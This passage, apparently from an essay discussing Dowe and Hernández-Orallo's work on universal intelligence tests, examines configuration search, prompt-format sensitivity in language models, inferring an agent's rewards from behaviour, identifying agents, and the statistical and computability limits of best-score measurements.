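The anytime test already handles time in this way. Its time slots grow on a fixed schedule, however well the agent does, although the preprint describes the test as slowing down when the agent's results are poor.

The argument for adapting the test's settings to the agent is that there is too little time to try every combination. Suppose working time, exposition time and resolution can each take ten values. That makes 1,000 configurations, and testing the agent for a minute in each would take almost 17 hours. If the agent's score improves whenever one setting gets closer to its best value, the tester can adjust the three settings one after another and finish in about 30 minutes.

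But if the agent scores zero until all three settings are right, each failure rules out only one configuration and gives no clue where to look next. An adaptive test would then do no better than a fixed list. Unfamiliar agents may often be like this, which would help explain why, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say, finding the right configuration for an animal can take decades in the hardest cases. So "necessarily" is too strong, though adapting the test is good practical advice when partial success is possible.

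Testers can also avoid much of the search by using what they already know. In *Universal Tests*, a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) accepts specialised tests for familiar agents and compares them to thermometers. A medical thermometer would melt in lava, but it measures the same physical quantity as a thermometer made for volcanoes.

### Prompts as interfaces

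Language models are a simple case of the interface problem, because a tester can change a prompt's wording or layout without changing the question. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures the effect of such changes, including typos and extra spaces, quotation marks or newlines. It compares the rankings of six open-weight models before and after each change.

A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though two neighbouring models trading places would be enough to count. Some changes had larger effects. When the prompts contained no worked examples, padding them with quotation marks and newlines reduced the rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67, where 1 would mean no change. With worked examples, the same padding reduced it to 0.73, and rankings were generally more stable. The examples may help a model get used to the format, somewhat as practice helped the two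 humans with Ayumu's task.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) gives some evidence about the cause. It covers 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks, with five kinds of prompt wrapper meant to change only the format of the answer. The experimenters padded the prompts to a fixed number of characters to limit the effect of length. Much of the difference in accuracy was associated with whether the scoring software could extract an answer from the output. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer that the software fails to recognise, which is a mild version of what happened to Kate Allatt.

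Whether this is unfair depends on the task. If another program has to read the output, following the format is part of the ability being tested. If the tester wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic, the format belongs to the interface, and the preprint's equation suggests trying several formats and counting each model's best score. The tester would still have to decide which prompts to allow. An extra newline doesn't help with the arithmetic, but a hint about how to break the problem into steps comes closer to displaying a + b.

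## What if the tester does not know the agent's rewards, or where the agent is?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe five levels of universality, based on what the tester knows at the start. Their table gives no examples, but one would be someone who tests a language model with different prompts. That tester at least knows where the model is and that it responds to text, while other testers start with less knowledge.

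| Level | Configuration | Milieu | Rewards | Agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Known | Known | Known | An adult taking a written test in their own language |
| 2 | Unknown | Known | Known | Known | A chimpanzee that works for fruit at a touch screen, when nobody knows how long the display should last |
| 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Known | Kate Allatt, who presumably wanted to be understood, before anyone noticed her blinking |
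| 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known | An unfamiliar sea creature in a tank |
| 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A radio signal that may or may not come from somebody |

The table comes from the preprint. In the abstract of the published article, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list the same four factors, with the milieu before the resolution, and mention "several levels" without numbering them.

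It makes sense for the agent to come last, since a tester can hardly know what an agent wants without knowing that it exists. The rest of the order is more of a convention. For example, if an anonymous account on a social network belongs to a program, the tester knows that the program reads and writes text but may not know what it is trying to achieve, and this case fits none of the five rows. Four factors that are each known or unknown give 16 combinations, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that combinations outside the five rows occur and that knowledge may be partial. They expect a test to become less reliable and less efficient, and probably less valid, as the tester knows less.

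### Getting an agent to attempt the task

A tester who knows what an agent wants can condition the agent by giving it more of that when it does well and less when it does badly. At level 3, the tester still has to find a channel that reaches the agent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest acting on the environment, watching for reactions, and starting with tasks so easy that the agent will get some right by accident. A chimpanzee pressing one of three buttons at random has less than a 2% chance of missing the banana ten times in a row. If the first banana required five correct presses in a row, each attempt would have only a 1 in 243 chance of success, and the chimpanzee might well lose interest before discovering that there was a task.

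At level 4, the tester can see that the agent reacts but can't tell whether it is attempting the task. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 workshop paper by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, gives the example of a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test. The child might answer the questions, tick the boxes in a pretty pattern or ignore the test.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose learning the agent's goals by observing its habits, seeing which changes it resists, and interacting with it, as ethologists do with animals and children do with bugs. Statistical measures of how strongly an agent and its surroundings affect each other might automate part of this, though the preprint leaves open whether that would work. Once the tester has worked out the goals, the test can continue as at level 3, and the earlier interactions help the tester choose the channel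 and the settings.

An experienced human examiner might do this better than any fixed procedure, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still want a formal, standardised one, because an intelligent examiner may improvise and may not be fair.

### Good at avoiding fruit, or bad at getting it?

Suppose an animal has two buttons, one that delivers fruit and one that does nothing, and it avoids the fruit button 90% of the time. It may dislike fruit and be good at avoiding it, or like fruit and be bad at getting it. Both explanations predict the same presses, so watching another thousand won't show which is right. But if getting what it wants counts as 1 and failing counts as −1, the animal averages 0.8 on the first explanation and −0.8 on the second.

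The second explanation sounds silly because we assume that animals are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation can't replace such an assumption. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

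Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so collecting more data makes no difference. They find that choosing the simplest explanation of the agent's behavior, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that an agent good at avoiding fruit is redescribed as one bad at seeking it, adds only a few bits. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does, or that it is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that a sensible account of a human's goals would be longer than these, because it would have to specify the strength of each bias.

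The result depends on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. On a contrived machine, the sensible explanation could have the shortest program. The result applies to machines on which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

### Which assumptions would help?

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions that would make the inference possible. They first assume that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, but this is not enough, because the agent could be bad at getting what it wants in all of them. They therefore also assume either that the agent's behaviour is close to the best possible, or that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks. For example, if the animal with the fruit button were thirsty and chose a water button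 90% of the time, it would probably be good at getting what it wants, and so would probably dislike fruit.

Shah and colleagues tried both approaches with a neural network that learned how simulated agents plan. It could infer rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed this gain. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, did better by training a model to predict rewards directly from examples of behaviour with known rewards. It performed close to the maximum on the benchmark from the 2019 work. However, the new behaviour has to come from the same distribution as the examples, and a tester can't guarantee this for an unknown agent. For instance, examples of dog behaviour might help a tester infer the rewards of wolves, but probably not those of octopuses.

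Assuming that the agent acts almost optimally is awkward in an intelligence test, because the tester is trying to measure something close to how well the agent gets what it wants.

If the agent is a program, the tester may be able to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may call because she wants his money and thinks her cards will win, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer could tell which explanation was right by examining the algorithm that produced it, if they knew what its variables stood for.

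However, a test may only need an incentive that makes the agent attempt a fixed task, without settling what the agent wants. If the animal avoids fruit 90% of the time, the tester can deliver fruit for wrong answers and nothing for right ones, and should then get 90% correct answers. An agent that is reliably wrong can tell the answers apart as well as one that is reliably right. The tester could also try light, warmth or company as an incentive and keep whatever works best, much as the test does with configurations.

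The correct answers have to stay fixed while the tester varies the rewards. If the tester could also choose which behaviour counted as success, even a stone could pass, because lying still could be the correct answer. If an agent scores no better than chance with every reward tried, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or doesn't want any of the rewards.

### Finding the agent in the first place

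At level 5, the tester has an environment but doesn't know what in it, if anything, could take a test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A signal with very low Kolmogorov complexity, such as the regular beat of a pulsar, suggests a simple physical process, while very high complexity suggests noise. A message should fall in between, like human language, and its later parts should build on earlier ones. The computer scientist Chris Wallace suggested that a message to strangers might start with arithmetic, then move on to Turing machines (a mathematical model of computers) and then the spectrum of hydrogen.

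This would be a useful filter, but it can miss a well-compressed or encrypted message, which looks like noise, and it can wrongly flag the many natural processes that produce patterns neither repetitive nor random. A tester can prove that a signal has structure by finding a short program that produces it. But because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no general method can prove that a long signal has no structure.

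Unlike an astronomer, the preprint's tester can interact with whatever is there and see whether it responds. Even then, the intelligence may belong to a group, such as a swarm, rather than to any of its members, and a group's goals are usually harder to recognise. Very simple things can also qualify as agents. Some researchers count the gliders in Conway's Game of Life, small patterns that move across a grid under a few fixed rules, as minimal cognitive agents. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore suggest using simpler tests first to rule out poor candidates.

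In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a more exact way to judge whether a candidate is an agent. They describe a system both as a device that turns inputs into outputs and as an agent pursuing a goal, then compare how well each description predicts its behaviour. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a long list of numerical weights, while a thermostat is a borderline case.

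Orseau and colleagues assume that agents are roughly rational and that somebody has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, which is the hardest part of level 5. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers algorithms that identify agents from causal experiments, in which the experimenter changes parts of a system and records the effects. The experimenter still has to choose which variables to include, and that choice can decide whether the algorithms find an agent.

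Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. An observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what makes a goal meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, unless they have some principle for excluding such goals. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, a level 5 tester may not know which things are agents, but must already have decided what would count as one. In an ant colony, for example, that decision determines whether the test-taker is the ant or the colony.

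### Is the best score too low or too high?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that a universal test will tend to underestimate intelligence, because the score is the best result under the conditions the tester tried, and it is always possible that the agent would have done better under others. They think this happened for many years with animals and with people from other cultures.

The argument is sound if the tester knows the agent's exact score in each configuration. In a real test, results also depend on luck, so choosing the best of many results tends to select a lucky one.

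An agent that guesses on two-choice questions has a true score of 0.5 in every configuration. If it answers 25 questions in each of 20 configurations, its best score will average about 0.685, or roughly 17 correct answers out of 25. With 1,000 configurations, the average rises to about 0.81. Searching more configurations therefore makes a guesser look more capable. Longer sessions reduce the error, and with 2,500 questions in each of the 20 configurations, the best score averages about 0.52. The preprint's equation avoids the problem by assuming infinitely long sessions, which no tester can run.

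The tester can correct this by testing the agent again in the winning configuration, with new questions, and reporting only the new result. The guesser then averages 0.5. If an agent's ability hasn't changed, its new result will on average equal its true score in that configuration, which can't be higher than its true score in the best configuration. So the preprint's claim about underestimation holds only after a retest.

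Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention double-checking in connection with another kind of overestimation, in which people credit an animal or a robot with more intelligence because it looks human. They consider this less common than underestimation and say that testers can always double-check once they have fixed the conditions. Double-checking works well against lucky guesses but would help less here, because an examiner who was impressed by a humanlike appearance the first time may well be impressed again.

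### When the search trains the agent

A long search can also raise the score by making the agent more capable. A 17-hour search through 1,000 configurations would give the agent 17 hours of practice, and practice made a difference even in Ayumu's memory task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that, in theory, the right sequence of inputs can make any universal Turing machine as intelligent as one likes, since such a machine can simulate any behaviour. A test that trained the agent would mix the intelligence it already had with the intelligence it was able to acquire.

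Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that the problem can disappear for artificial agents that the tester can reset to the same saved state before each round. A tester can't reset a chimpanzee this way, but might search for good settings with one chimpanzee and then test another, if the two are similar enough for the settings to carry over.

Bieger and colleagues would object to treating all such learning as contamination. They complain that research on testing general-purpose systems has tended to ignore "the adaptation process itself" and measure performance at a single point in time. They want tests to measure how fast a system learns, how much it retains, whether learning one task helps with another and whether new learning damages old skills. Resetting the agent before every session would erase most of this evidence.

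The objection only partly applies to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's approach, since an agent in the anytime test has to learn how each new environment works while being timed. But the test does not separately measure what the agent carries over from one environment to the next. If the agent is a program, a tester could run two copies through the same search, resetting one before each session and letting the other keep its memory. The difference between their scores would show how much the second copy had learned from earlier sessions.

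### What "at best semi-computable" means

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say in their abstract that the most general universal test may not be feasible and "might only be theoretically semi-computable." A quantity is semi-computable in this sense if a computation can approach it from below without ever showing how close it is.

Suppose that in every configuration the tester can calculate a lower bound on the agent's true score, and that this bound rises towards the true score as the session gets longer. The tester can work through an endless list of configurations in ever longer rounds, keeping the highest bound found so far. That figure never falls, and it gets arbitrarily close to the best score the agent could achieve. But the tester never knows when to stop, because the agent might score much higher in the next configuration.

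Average rewards alone don't provide such a minimum, because they can fall as well as rise. An agent that averages 0.8 after 100 trials might average 0.3 in the long run, and a tester who had recorded 0.8 as a minimum would never correct the mistake. To get a safe minimum from an average, the tester would need to know how fast it converges. For example, if the average after 100 trials were always within 0.1 of its final value, 0.7 would be a safe minimum.

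If there are infinitely many configurations, even the tester's best guess may never become accurate. For example, an agent that likes novelty might answer the first k questions correctly in the kth configuration, then lose interest and earn nothing more. Its long-run average is 0 in every configuration. But if in round k the tester asks k questions in each of the first k configurations, the newest one always shows a perfect score.

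The qualification "at best" therefore matters. In Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards are never negative, so the running total can only go up, and the total at any point is a minimum for the final score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had good practical reasons for switching to averages of positive and negative rewards, but an average can fall, so the average so far is not a minimum for the final score.

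Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest two ways around this problem. The first is to limit the resources of the configurations, milieux, reward systems and agents under consideration, which could make the score computable and even allow the test to finish within a fixed time. The sessions also need a time limit, because measuring the long-run average in even a single configuration can take forever. The second is to restrict the test to a niche, such as a simple simulated world, an online game or a social network, where the tester knows some of the four factors in advance. They call a fully universal test that covers every agent in the physical world in a reasonable time "just a theoretical idea".

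Both solutions change what the score means, because it now describes the agent's best performance within the limits the tester chose. If the tester allows at most a minute per response, a plant that needs an hour to respond will score the same as a stone.
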